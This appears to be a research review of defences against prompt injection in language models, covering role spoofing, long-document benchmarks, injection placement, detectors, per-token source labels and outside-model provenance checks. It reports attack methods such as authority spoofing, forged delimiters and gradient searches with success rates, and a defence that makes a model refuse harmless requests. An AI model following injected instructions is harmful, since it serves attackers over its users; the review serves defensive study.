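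*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models with injected requests that combined imitation markers, which reach the model as ordinary text, with wording like a user's. On one group of AgentDojo tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out the injected requests 29.7% of the time and the same requests from the real user 28.6% of the time, so the forged requests worked about as well as real ones. Across six models, the rate for injected requests was between 63% and 104% of the rate for real ones. The attacker could insert any characters into the tool output, which some real tools would prevent.

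Edelman and colleagues trace the problem to training data in which style, formatting and reserved tokens nearly always agree. Such data doesn't force a model to rely on the reserved tokens alone. As with the shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found, correcting a model's reliance on one cue can make it rely more on another. In small models trained on artificial conversations, learning to resist misleading content made them more vulnerable to misleading structure. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B against misleading content, it still treated forged structure as genuine.

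## How defences hold up as documents grow longer

Most injection benchmarks use inputs of a few hundred tokens at most, while a contract or an email thread can run to tens of thousands. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Several defences that had stopped almost every attack on short inputs failed most of the time on these longer documents. The long tests also differed from the short ones in other ways, so length alone may not explain the failures.

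### Four tasks with long documents

The benchmark's four tasks are reviewing a research paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change and summarising an email thread. The attacker wants, respectively, a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9, a "qualified" verdict, approval of the code, or a link in the summary. GPT-5 wrote 100 documents for each task, and Liu and colleagues added real ones, including rejected conference papers and emails from the energy company Enron. In authority spoofing, the most effective of the simple attacks, the attacker poses as someone with authority over the task, such as the conference's organisers, and doesn't need to forge delimiters.

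The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B with each defence. The middle column covers three short benchmarks, and the last column averages the four long tasks.

| Defence | How it works | Short inputs | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28–67% | 98% |
| Delimiters | Markers around the document | 28–63% | 96% |
| Sandwich | The task again after the document | 28–62% | 96% |
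| SecInfer | Extra computation while answering | 0–1% | 91% |
| PromptLocate | Finds and removes injected text | 0% | 45% |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | Fine-tuning to ignore instructions in data | 0–1% | 78% |

Delimiters made almost no difference at either length, so document length can't explain their failure. MetaSecAlign is more relevant here because it depends on scope. The trusted instruction goes in the user role and the document in a separate input role, and the model has to treat everything in the input role as data, however far it is from the tag. On real résumés, attacks succeeded 100% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 42% of the time against ordinary Llama.

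Newer models are also vulnerable. Authority spoofing succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, while the model gave the attacker's preferred result in 8% of cases without any attack. But for GPT models, the researchers put the document in the user message, which has some authority under OpenAI's ranking, so the 61% doesn't measure how well GPT-5.6 ignores instructions in tool output.

### Length or a different test?

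Part of the gap between short and long benchmarks comes from a difference in attacks. Liu and colleagues say the comparison uses one attack throughout, a combination of older tricks, but their figures for long documents match their results for authority spoofing. With the older combination, undefended Llama averages about 65% on the four long tasks, which is within the range for short inputs.

The attacker's goal differs too. Someone who asks for a review wants a rating, and the injected instruction is also to give a rating, so the model can't dismiss it as an unrelated task. This difference matters even when length doesn't change. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested SecAlign++, a defence closely related to MetaSecAlign, on questions about retrieved passages. Injected instructions to do something else succeeded 5% of the time, while injected false answers to the user's own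 question succeeded 58% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment on paper review in which they kept the paper, the attack and the model the same and changed only how much of the paper the model received.

| Text supplied | No defence | Delimiters | SecInfer | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 91% | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 91% | 93% | 19% | 2% |
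| Full paper | 98% | 96% | 91% | 45% | 78% |

SecInfer failed even when given only the abstract, so the cause must be something about the task or the attack, not the length. MetaSecAlign was perfect on the abstract but failed on the full paper, which is good evidence that added text weakens it.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the last row is identical to the averages over all four tasks. For paper review alone, another table in the benchmark lists 100% for MetaSecAlign and 56% for PromptLocate. Both sets of figures show a steep rise, but three lengths are too few to show where between two sections and a full paper MetaSecAlign begins to fail. The result applies only to the 8-billion-parameter version, and Liu and colleagues warn that the 70-billion-parameter version may do better.

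### The same questions at two lengths

In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) tested the same 694 questions with a short text and a long one to isolate the effect of length. They started from question-answering passages of roughly 100 to 300 words. A language model identified the sentence containing the answer, then expanded the text before and after it without giving the answer away. The long versions average 4,032 words, or about 4,900 tokens.

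The table shows how average attack success across five kinds of attack changed from the short to the long version. MINE, the researchers' own method, splits the text into short passages and keeps only those most relevant to the question and most similar to each other.

| Defence | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% → 87% | 70% → 76% | 76% → 73% |
| Reminder not to follow instructions in the data | 90% → 85% | 43% → 81% | 71% → 71% |
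| Warning about malicious content | 86% → 87% | 51% → 80% | 65% → 59% |
| Spotlighting | 74% → 62% | 57% → 58% | 61% → 52% |
| Sandwich | 62% → 52% | 29% → 25% | 33% → 28% |
| RAGDefender, which removes passages unlike the rest | 83% → 87% | 52% → 81% | 69% → 66% |
| MELON, which reruns the model without the user's task | 46% → 21% | 14% → 11% | 16% → 12% |
| INDIRECT-PIA, a trained detector and remover | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
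| MINE | 0.5% → 1.6% | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0.5% → 0.7% |

Length alone had little effect on undefended models, but it badly weakened three defences on Llama-3.1-70B. Two of those defences are instructions that appear once in the prompt. The reminder helped the model resist attacks that forge the boundaries between turns in short texts, where 23% of them succeeded, but 89% succeeded in texts of 4,000 words.

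The other two models don't show this pattern. On the smaller Llama, neither the reminder nor the warning had helped much in the first place, so there was little protection to lose. On Qwen, the warning helped, and slightly more on long texts.

The sandwich defence improved with length on all three models, probably because it repeats the question after the text, which keeps the question close to the answer however long the text is. It failed in the paper-review experiment, but it had already failed there on the abstract, where attacks succeeded 90% of the time.

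A system can also have a low attack rate and still be useless. MELON answered fewer questions correctly than an undefended model at both lengths. INDIRECT-PIA stopped every attack, but when the injection imitated a natural change of topic in a conversation, the three models answered at most 26% of questions correctly.

These five attacks were fixed in advance. Phan and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knew how MINE works and hid two injections in passages on the document's own topic, one at each end. On Llama-3.1-70B, the attack now succeeded more often on longer documents against most defences. Its success rate rose from 61% to 98% with the reminder, from 16% to 40% with the sandwich defence and from 5% to 23% with MINE. MINE's settings may explain part of its increase. It keeps 40 passages of a long text but only 5 of a short one, so an injected passage has more chances to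 get through.

### When longer inputs make attacks less successful

Injected instructions can also become less effective in a longer text. Geng and colleagues tested questions from the HotpotQA dataset with a short set of passages and with one about five times as long. Without a defence, a bare injected instruction succeeded 50% of the time on the short version and 14% on the long one. The same kind of instruction succeeded 85% of the time when the model had to summarise government reports about as long as the long version. This is probably because a model can answer a question from a few relevant sentences, whereas a summary draws on the whole document. An adaptive attack that rewrote its instruction after each failure succeeded 100% of the time in all three settings.

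The task also mattered more than length for SecAlign++. It kept the success rate of fixed attacks at 3% or less on three sets of long documents for question answering and retrieval. On news summarization, where the documents were about half as long, the rate reached 37%.

Tests on agents gave a similar result. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same injected instruction in different files, messages and web pages, and counted only the cases in which the agent had read it. Across 15 files in coding projects, the rank correlation between a file's length and the success rate of attacks in it against GPT-5.4 was −0.34, on a scale from −1 to 1. Attacks tended to succeed slightly less often in longer files, but the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

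Fifteen files are too few to show that length has no effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.2. The data are compatible with no effect, or with a large one that favours the defender, but not with a strong tendency for longer files to help the attacker. File length also differs from context length, because an agent may read a short file after processing many others.

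Guo and colleagues' comparison of short and long tasks comes closer to testing context length. Attacks succeeded 23.8% of the time when the agent had a single coding job, 12.2% when it had two or three, and 10.7% when it had four or five. The longer tasks gave the agent more work as well as more text, and either could explain the drop. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the agent became better at recognising attacks. In separate tests with GPT-5.4, the agent ignored 67% of failed injections without comment and explicitly rejected only 33%.

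GPT-5.6 followed the fixed instruction in at most 0.6% of cases in each of the three settings that Guo and colleagues tested, compared with 61% under authority spoofing. Such low rates don't guarantee security. In one test on GPT-5.4, three standard attack templates never succeeded, but an attack-writing model trained only against GPT-4o succeeded 33% of the time.

### Position within the document

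In a long document, the attacker can also choose where to put the injection. Position mattered most in Liu and colleagues' code reviews, where attacks on undefended Llama succeeded 53% of the time when placed on the first line and 87% on the last. In paper review, the rate rose only from 92% to 100%, and for résumés it was 100% at every position.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026), which covers attacks that plant false entries in an agent's memory, reports a different pattern. Its position test used 100 documents with a strict form of spotlighting. The table gives success rates at three positions, and the memory figures come from attacks on the model's general behaviour.

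| Test | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review, Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Email summary, Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Agent using tools, GPT-4o | 40% | 40% | 51% |
| Coding agent, GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 13% |
| Agent memory, Kimi-K2.6 | 6% | 58% | 3% |
| Agent memory, GPT-5.5 | 3% | 8% | 4% |

An injection at the end of a document is usually nearer to the model's answer and farther from the trusted instruction, which may explain the first three rows. The Kimi result needs another explanation, possibly that an instruction stands out at the very edge of marked text but looks like part of the document when it sits between ordinary paragraphs. For jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that a harmful goal works better at the start of a long context than at the end.

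Since the best position for an injection varies so much, a benchmark that always uses one position can make a defence look stronger than it is. Fine-tuning can worsen the problem by teaching a model a position shortcut, like the one Wang and colleagues found. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On one set of questions, a Llama-3 model tuned with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The untuned model refused them 0.5% and 4% of the time. The tuned model had apparently learned to treat a request late in the prompt as an attack. Such a model can do well on tests that place the injection last. These prompts were short, so the experiment doesn't show what the shortcut does in prompts of thousands of tokens.

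### Detectors and false alarms

Some systems scan a document for injections before the model processes it. On Liu and colleagues' long documents, most of these detectors either flagged clean text or missed attacks. DataSentinel flagged every clean research paper, while two other detectors missed every attack in all four tasks. Geng and colleagues found that, with no attack present, DataSentinel lowered the model's score on the short version of HotpotQA only from 0.94 to 0.93, but on the long version it cut the score from 0.54 to 0.13 by rejecting clean documents.

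An obvious remedy is to split the document into segments and reject it if the detector flags any of them. If the detector wrongly flags a clean segment with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that it rejects a clean document of m segments is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If a detector checks a document in 256-token segments and wrongly flags 1% of clean segments, it has about a 54% chance of rejecting a clean document of 20,000 tokens and will almost certainly reject one of a million tokens. To keep false alarms on the million-token document at 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one clean segment in 390,000. When Liu and colleagues varied the segment size, shorter segments let fewer attacks through but caused many more false alarms, and no size gave any detector a good balance.

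### Possible causes and longer contexts

Nobody has identified the mechanism by which document length affects defences that work inside the model. Liu and colleagues suggest that context dilution and changes in position may be causes, and note that separating them would require studying the model's attention or internal representations. Phan and colleagues also attribute the failure of the reminder and the warning on Llama-3.1-70B to dilution. But the same warning should have been just as diluted on Qwen, where it became slightly more effective.

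In a jailbreak experiment, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, isolated the effect of distance more cleanly by inserting passages from public-domain books between a safety instruction in the system prompt and a harmful request. Without the passages, the instruction protected Qwen3.5-4B about as well as their other defences. As the passages grew longer, its protection weakened, until the model did worse than with the same passages and no safety instruction. Defences that changed the model's computation at every token stayed effective at all the lengths tested.

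This fits the idea that an instruction given once loses influence with distance, but it doesn't explain why the instruction eventually became harmful. The request also came from the user, so the model didn't have to identify whose words it was processing. An ordinary transformer may behave differently from Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid in which three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent design that did well on state tracking.

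No published injection test appears to use texts close to a million tokens long. The long texts in MINE are about half a percent of that length, and those in LongPIBench reach a few percent. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) uses up to 200,000 tokens of padding, but it measures agents' task performance and their refusals of harmful requests, without injections. Performance dropped markedly from about 100,000 tokens and then quickly approached zero. An injection test at such lengths would therefore also have to report how often the model completes the user's task, because a model that can no longer follow any instruction would appear to resist every attack.

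## Labelling every token with its source

With delimiters alone, the model has to infer each token's source. The software that assembles the prompt already has this information and can pass it to the model alongside the tokens, as a list of numeric source labels, one per token. The model then encodes each label in that token's vector.

Nothing an attacker writes in an email can change the labels, because the software assigns them without looking at the content. The signal is also as strong at the last token of a long email as at the first.

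### Adding a vector or rotating one

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a learned vector for each source. With their method, ISE, a token's starting vector becomes

z(i) = e(x(i)) + s(h(i)) + p(i)

where h(i) is the token's label, from 0 to 3 for system, user, data and the model's own output, and s(h(i)) is the vector for that label. (Models such as Llama supply position inside attention instead, so p(i) drops out.) The only extra parameters are one vector per source, which the model learns during fine-tuning.

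Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, add no parameters at all. Their method, which gives the paper its name, leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged and rotates those of data tokens by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in pairs, swaps the two numbers in each pair and changes one sign:

(x1, x2, x3, x4, …) → (−x2, x1, −x4, x3, …)

Suppose the embedding of "send" is (3, 1), and ISE has learned the vector (1, 0) for user text and (0, 2) for data.

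| Method | "send" in the user's request | "send" in an email |
|---|---|---|
| ISE | (4, 1) | (3, 3) |
| ASIDE | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |

The two ASIDE vectors are at right angles, since 3·(−1) + 1·3 = 0, and the distance between them is always √2 times the length of the original embedding. With ISE, the distance depends on the learned vectors and may be small. Rotation also preserves the lengths and angles among data tokens, so "invoice" stays as close to "bill" as before. When Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

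In two dimensions, (−1, 3) could also be the ordinary embedding of another word, but such a collision is unlikely in thousands of dimensions. With either method, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with perfect accuracy right after the embedding step on Llama 3.1 8B.

### What ISE adds to delimiters

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 instructions with model answers, and measured robust accuracy, the share of attacks that fail. Each attack ended the data with a request to print a certain word. With reserved delimiters alone, the model resisted 50.6% of attacks across four kinds. Adding ISE raised this to 66.4%.

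When the training data included injections, delimiters alone reached 99.2%, so ISE had little left to improve. ISE helped more when the attacker placed the request at both ends of the data, a placement that did not appear in the training examples. It raised robust accuracy there from 82.9% to 90.3%.

For a second benchmark, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on a larger set of conversations and tested it against injections from outside data and from users, attempts to extract the system prompt, and harmful requests. ISE improved average robust accuracy by up to 18.68 points over the same model with its usual reserved tokens.

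These gains come from adding labels to reserved delimiters. A further test on Llama-2-13B, with 17 kinds of attack, separates the two.

| Prompt format | Ordinary training data | Training data with injections |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text headings | 24.8% | 90.0% |
| Plain-text headings and ISE | 24.5% | 94.6% |
| Reserved delimiters | 24.8% | 99.7% |
| Reserved delimiters and ISE | 51.0% | 99.8% |

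With ordinary training data, neither labels nor reserved delimiters helped alone, but together they doubled robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using both. This weakens the case for replacing delimiters with labels, at least when the labels are added only at the input.

The researchers also gave injected data the label for user text, changing nothing else. Robust accuracy against a simple attack fell by 6 to 10 points, depending on the training data, so the model was using the label. But at least 70% of attacks still failed with the wrong label, so most of the model's resistance came from other cues.

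### ASIDE without training on attacks

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on a version of Alpaca with no injections. Their baseline also had reserved delimiters and a prompt explaining which part was data. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part. The score is the share of cases where the model ignored the instruction in the data part, counting only cases where it followed the same instruction in the instruction part.

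ASIDE's gains on this score ranged from 12.3 points on Llama 2 7B to 44.1 points on Mistral 7B. In the same test, Mistral also followed fewer of the instructions added to the instruction part, 25% compared with 45% before. It did about as well as before on a general test of answer quality.

Gains against prompt injection were smaller. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the six models.

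| Attack | Delimiters | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in emails, web pages and tables | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| Commands in code | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| Request at the end of the data | 46% | 46% | 28% |
| Request at both ends of the data | 45% | 51% | 36% |

The results averaged in the last row differ widely between models. ASIDE reduced success from 45% to 8% on Qwen3 8B and from 24% to 11% on Mistral, but the average across the other four models stayed at about 50%. Qwen3's baseline varied widely between its three runs, so the size of its improvement is uncertain.

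ISE improved robustness much less here than in Wu and colleagues' own tests. Both teams tested Llama-2-13B against the same four kinds of attack, but robust accuracy rose from 50.6% to 66.4% in Wu and colleagues' tests and from 54.7% to 55.8% in Zverev and colleagues'. The teams used different versions of the training data and different prompt formats, and nobody has established which difference matters.

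One possible cause is the size of the learned vectors. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, found that small initial label vectors worked on Llama but had too little effect on Qwen, whose internal vectors are much larger. Starting with label vectors five times as large fixed this. A rotation avoids the problem because the change it makes is proportional to the embedding's size.

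ASIDE's signal also persists better than ISE's through the model's layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier's ability to separate instructions from data fell in later layers with ISE, to about the level of the model with delimiters alone, but stayed higher throughout with ASIDE. When Zverev and colleagues removed the rotation from only the injected tokens, the model followed the injected instruction almost twice as often, which shows that the rotation causes part of the protection.

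### Repeating the signal at every layer

If a signal fades on its way through the model, the software can add it again. Kariyappa and Suh give every layer its own set of label vectors. If x(i,j) is the vector of token i on entering layer j, and k(i) is the token's label, they replace it with

x′(i,j) = x(i,j) + s(j,k(i))

They also add a label vector after the last layer. For Llama-3.1-8B with three labels, this takes about 400,000 extra parameters, or 0.005% of the model.

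The researchers compared this method, AIR, with delimiters and ISE on three base models. They trained every model on injected examples, in one version to imitate correct answers and in another to prefer the correct answer to the attacker's. Fixed attacks then succeeded at most 1% of the time against every method. The harder test was a gradient search, in which the attacker has full access to the model and repeatedly changes 100 tokens to make the attacker's desired output more likely. The table gives the success rates for this search.

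| Model and training | Delimiters | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, imitation | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preferences | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preferences | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preferences | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

This is the best evidence that repeating a label helps, since all three methods used the same training and the search could take each defence into account. AIR did best in every row. ISE did worse than delimiters on the smallest model, so labelling every token at the input is not always an improvement.

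None of the methods stopped the attack completely. The search ran for only 50 steps against models trained by imitation and 200 against the others. The attacker's results kept improving with more steps, so a longer search would probably succeed more often.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, build the label into attention itself. They number the sources from 0 to 3, for the operator, the assistant's earlier output, the user and outside content. They add a vector for the source at the input, multiplied by a learned scale so that later processing doesn't drown it out. Then, in every layer, they adjust the attention score between tokens i and j by a learned number b that depends on the two sources:

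new score(i,j) = old score(i,j) + b(r(i), r(j))

A strongly negative b between the assistant and outside content makes the assistant draw less on that content. Zhang, Huang and Gu report near-zero attack success on four sets of injections and robustness to attackers with full access to the model.

### Attackers who adapt

The evidence on adaptive attackers is thin. Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE only against fixed attacks. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite injections to defeat ISE. ISE raised robust accuracy from 39.9% to 57.2% with one training set, from 13.5% to 34.6% with another, and from 65.4% to 69.7% with a third, which included injections. The attacker still succeeded against ISE between 30% and 65% of the time.

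ISE barely helped against adaptive jailbreaks. The models resisted at most 4% of them with ISE and at most 2% without it. This result is weak evidence about injection, because the attacker in a jailbreak is the user. The label correctly marks the request as the user's, but that doesn't show whether the request is harmful.

### Long documents

Wu and colleagues argue that the signal from a few delimiters is likely to weaken in long tasks, such as summarising a novel. But neither they, Zverev and colleagues, nor Kariyappa and Suh tested labels on long documents, so the main reason to prefer labels in long contexts remains a prediction.

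The closest evidence comes from role embeddings, which apply the same idea to chat roles. Researchers tested them on Llama 3 against many-shot jailbreaks, in which the user's message contains a fake conversation where an assistant repeatedly misbehaves. The more examples of misbehavior the message contains, the more likely the model is to continue the pattern. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 training examples, adding one vector to the user's tokens and another to the assistant's. This likelihood then rose more slowly with the number of misbehavior examples than it did after the same fine-tuning without the vectors. Adding the vectors at nearly every layer worked better than adding them only at the input. The models also became worse at continuing number sequences, probably because that task also requires learning from patterns in the prompt.

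Labels make the source of each token clear at any input length, but the model still has to give the trusted instruction enough weight. Suppose the instruction has 100 tokens, and the label gives each of them an attention score 5.2 higher than every other token's. The instruction then gets 90% of the attention when the document has 2,000 tokens but only 8% when it has 200,000. Keeping the share at 90% in the longer document would take a gap of about 9.8. The negative number b in Zhang, Huang and Gu's method creates such a gap, and it doesn't change with the length of the input. A model trained on short documents may therefore learn too small a gap for long ones, even if every label is correct. Labels may still work on long documents, because a model can learn sharper attention of its own, but the risk is a reason to test them there.

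### Why 99.99% may not be enough

A common argument for labels is that a model can learn to track sources accurately without being secure. Given reserved tokens that nobody can forge, a model can learn to track which part of the prompt it is in, and a very small circuit is enough. But training only makes the model right on most inputs. As errors become rarer, there are fewer left to train on, so the last few are the hardest to remove. Attackers search for those errors, so even a model that is right 99.99% of the time is not secure. Developers should therefore supply each token's source directly instead of relying on the model to learn it.

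The argument is sound about attackers, but a label guarantees only that information about the source is present. The model still has to learn how to use that information, and that learning can just as easily fail on 0.01% of inputs. ASIDE separates instructions from data perfectly at the input, yet requests at the end of the data still succeeded 28% of the time.

Reserved delimiters that untrusted text can't produce also determine each token's source in principle. Labels then make the source available from the first layer instead of after several, but they add no information.

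### Attention mixes labelled tokens

A label describes where a token came from, but the vector at that token soon contains information from other tokens. Suppose a prompt contains an email from a port agent, followed by an employee's question. When the model processes the question, attention copies information from the email into the vectors of the question's tokens. AIR still adds the user's label to those vectors at every layer, even though some of their information came from the port agent.

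Zhang, Huang and Gu's method leaves this indirect route open. The only strongly negative number in their design applies when the assistant's tokens attend to outside content. The user's tokens can still draw on an email that comes before them, and the assistant's tokens can then draw on the user's. Completely blocking both the direct and indirect routes would stop the model from summarising the email, so the model has to learn to use the email's content without obeying instructions in it.

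### Are instructions and data inseparable?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in a model that processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way. Their argument has three premises:

- Untrusted text influences the computation that decides whether to refuse a request or call a tool.
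- The model can't always recover the source of a token from its vector.
- Finite training can't cover every way of writing the same content.

The first premise is true of any model that can answer questions about a document, with or without labels.

For the second, Pant and colleagues use a standard result about guessing. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in guessing the source from a vector is

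½ · (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of vectors are, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. At TV = 0.9, even the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time. The word "the" has the same embedding in a system prompt and in an email, so its embedding alone can't reveal its source.

But a model also has the rest of the sequence, including the role tags. In deeper layers, the vector for "the" reflects its context, and Pant and colleagues assume that trusted and untrusted vectors overlap there. Their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B offer some support, since the two kinds of text were most distinct in an early-middle layer and less distinct near the output. However, their measure compares whole texts on average, so it can't show whether the vectors overlap. They also assume that delimiters can be forged, which is true in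 many current systems but not in one that encodes untrusted text separately.

The third premise is correct, but it shows only that training can't guarantee success, not that an attack must exist. A model could behave correctly on inputs that nobody tested.

The property they prove impossible to guarantee also differs from resistance to injection. It requires a model to make the same decisions about refusals and tool use whenever two untrusted inputs mean the same thing. A model that obeyed every injected command, whether in plain text or in base64, would meet this requirement. A model could also ignore every injected command and still fail the requirement, if it sometimes refused a harmless request because of its formatting.

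Pant and colleagues exempt models whose source labels are unforgeable and survive through every layer, such as ASIDE. This exemption is too generous, because ASIDE applies its rotation only once, at the input, and nothing ensures that later layers preserve it. A labelled model also learns from a finite number of examples, so by their own reasoning it has no guarantee either. The case for exemption is stronger for systems in which something outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead.

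### Who assigns the labels?

The software can label text correctly only if it knows the source. In the mail assistant, it can label everything from the mail program as data. But if the employee pastes an email into the chat and adds a request, both arrive through the user's channel. The software could record what the employee pasted, but people also paste instructions they wrote themselves in another window. Zverev and colleagues limit their method to applications where the division between instructions and data is clear in advance, and leave general-purpose chatbots to future work.

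Text that the model writes is harder to label. Suppose the model reads a malicious email and copies its command into a to-do list. The model wrote the list, but the command came from the attacker. Zhang, Huang and Gu rank the model's output between the operator's and the user's text, while Kariyappa and Suh rank it below outside data. A high rank gives the copied command more authority, but a low rank gives the model no reason to follow its own plan.

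The software could instead give everything the model writes the label of the least trusted text it has processed so far. This is safe, but once the agent reads its first email, its entire plan would count as untrusted. A less strict system would have to track which parts of the output came from which parts of the input, but attention mixes the parts of the input together.

### Hierarchies with many levels

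Real organisations have more levels of authority than system, user and data. A group chat may have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, and a coding agent may work with instruction files of different rank. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. Tags in the text marked each instruction's rank, and when instructions conflicted, the model had to follow the highest-ranking one.

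The best models passed fewer than half of the tasks, and results got worse as the number of levels grew. Changing only the way the prompt expressed the ranks lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%. To pass a task, a model must follow every winning instruction. The coding tasks average six such instructions, so a model that followed each one 86% of the time would pass only about 40% of the tasks, even if its code always worked. Nobody was trying to deceive the models, which suggests that comparing many ranks is difficult in itself.

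Source labels might make the ranks easier to detect, but nobody appears to have tested them with 12 levels. ISE and AIR learn a separate vector for each level, so they can't represent a level that an administrator creates after training. ASIDE would need more rotations, and if it used the same kind with 12 equally spaced angles, neighbouring levels would be only 30 degrees apart. Smaller angles gave worse separation in the two-level test, though other kinds of rotation could keep more levels far apart. A model that correctly detected every level would still have to work out which instructions conflict.

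### Editing cached values

Software can also use source labels without retraining the model. As a model processes a prompt, it stores every token's value vector at every layer for reuse while it writes. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces V-Steer, a method that edits these stored values. V-Steer finds the attention heads in which a lower-ranking instruction contributes more to the first word of the answer than the higher-ranking instruction it conflicts with. In those heads, it multiplies the higher-ranking instruction's values by a number above 1 and the lower-ranking instruction's values by a number below 1. Because an attention head's output is a weighted sum of values, this strengthens the higher-ranking instruction and weakens the other without changing the attention weights.

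In tests with simple conflicts, the share of answers that followed the system message rose from 6.8% to 83.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 4.9% to 92.0% in one setting on the 70-billion-parameter version. One such conflict is an instruction in the system message to answer in English when the user asks for French. The edit happens once, before the model starts to write, so it hardly slows the model down.

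V-Steer requires the locations of both conflicting instructions. These are easy to find when each instruction has its own message, but an injected command may be one sentence in a long email. Weakening the whole email leaves the model with less to summarise, while weakening only the command requires finding it first. With labels, the software needs to know only the email's source, but the model must be fine-tuned.

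### Enforcing provenance outside the model

These methods all try to influence the model's decisions, but ordinary code can make some of those decisions instead. The software around the mail assistant could record that an address came from an email and refuse to send files there unless the employee approves. If the code is correct and every message has to pass through it, the rule holds even when an attacker has completely deceived the model. Zverev and colleagues mention two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, that work outside the model to control the flow of instructions and data, and suggest combining them with ASIDE.

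Code of this kind can track sources more reliably than a model because it can keep a value separate from its label and pass both along unchanged. But once the model has read several emails and written a new sentence, the code has to assume that any of those emails may have influenced the sentence. Strict rules can also block useful work, such as sending a reply to an address given in an email. A rule about where files may go doesn't stop an email from making the model write a false summary.
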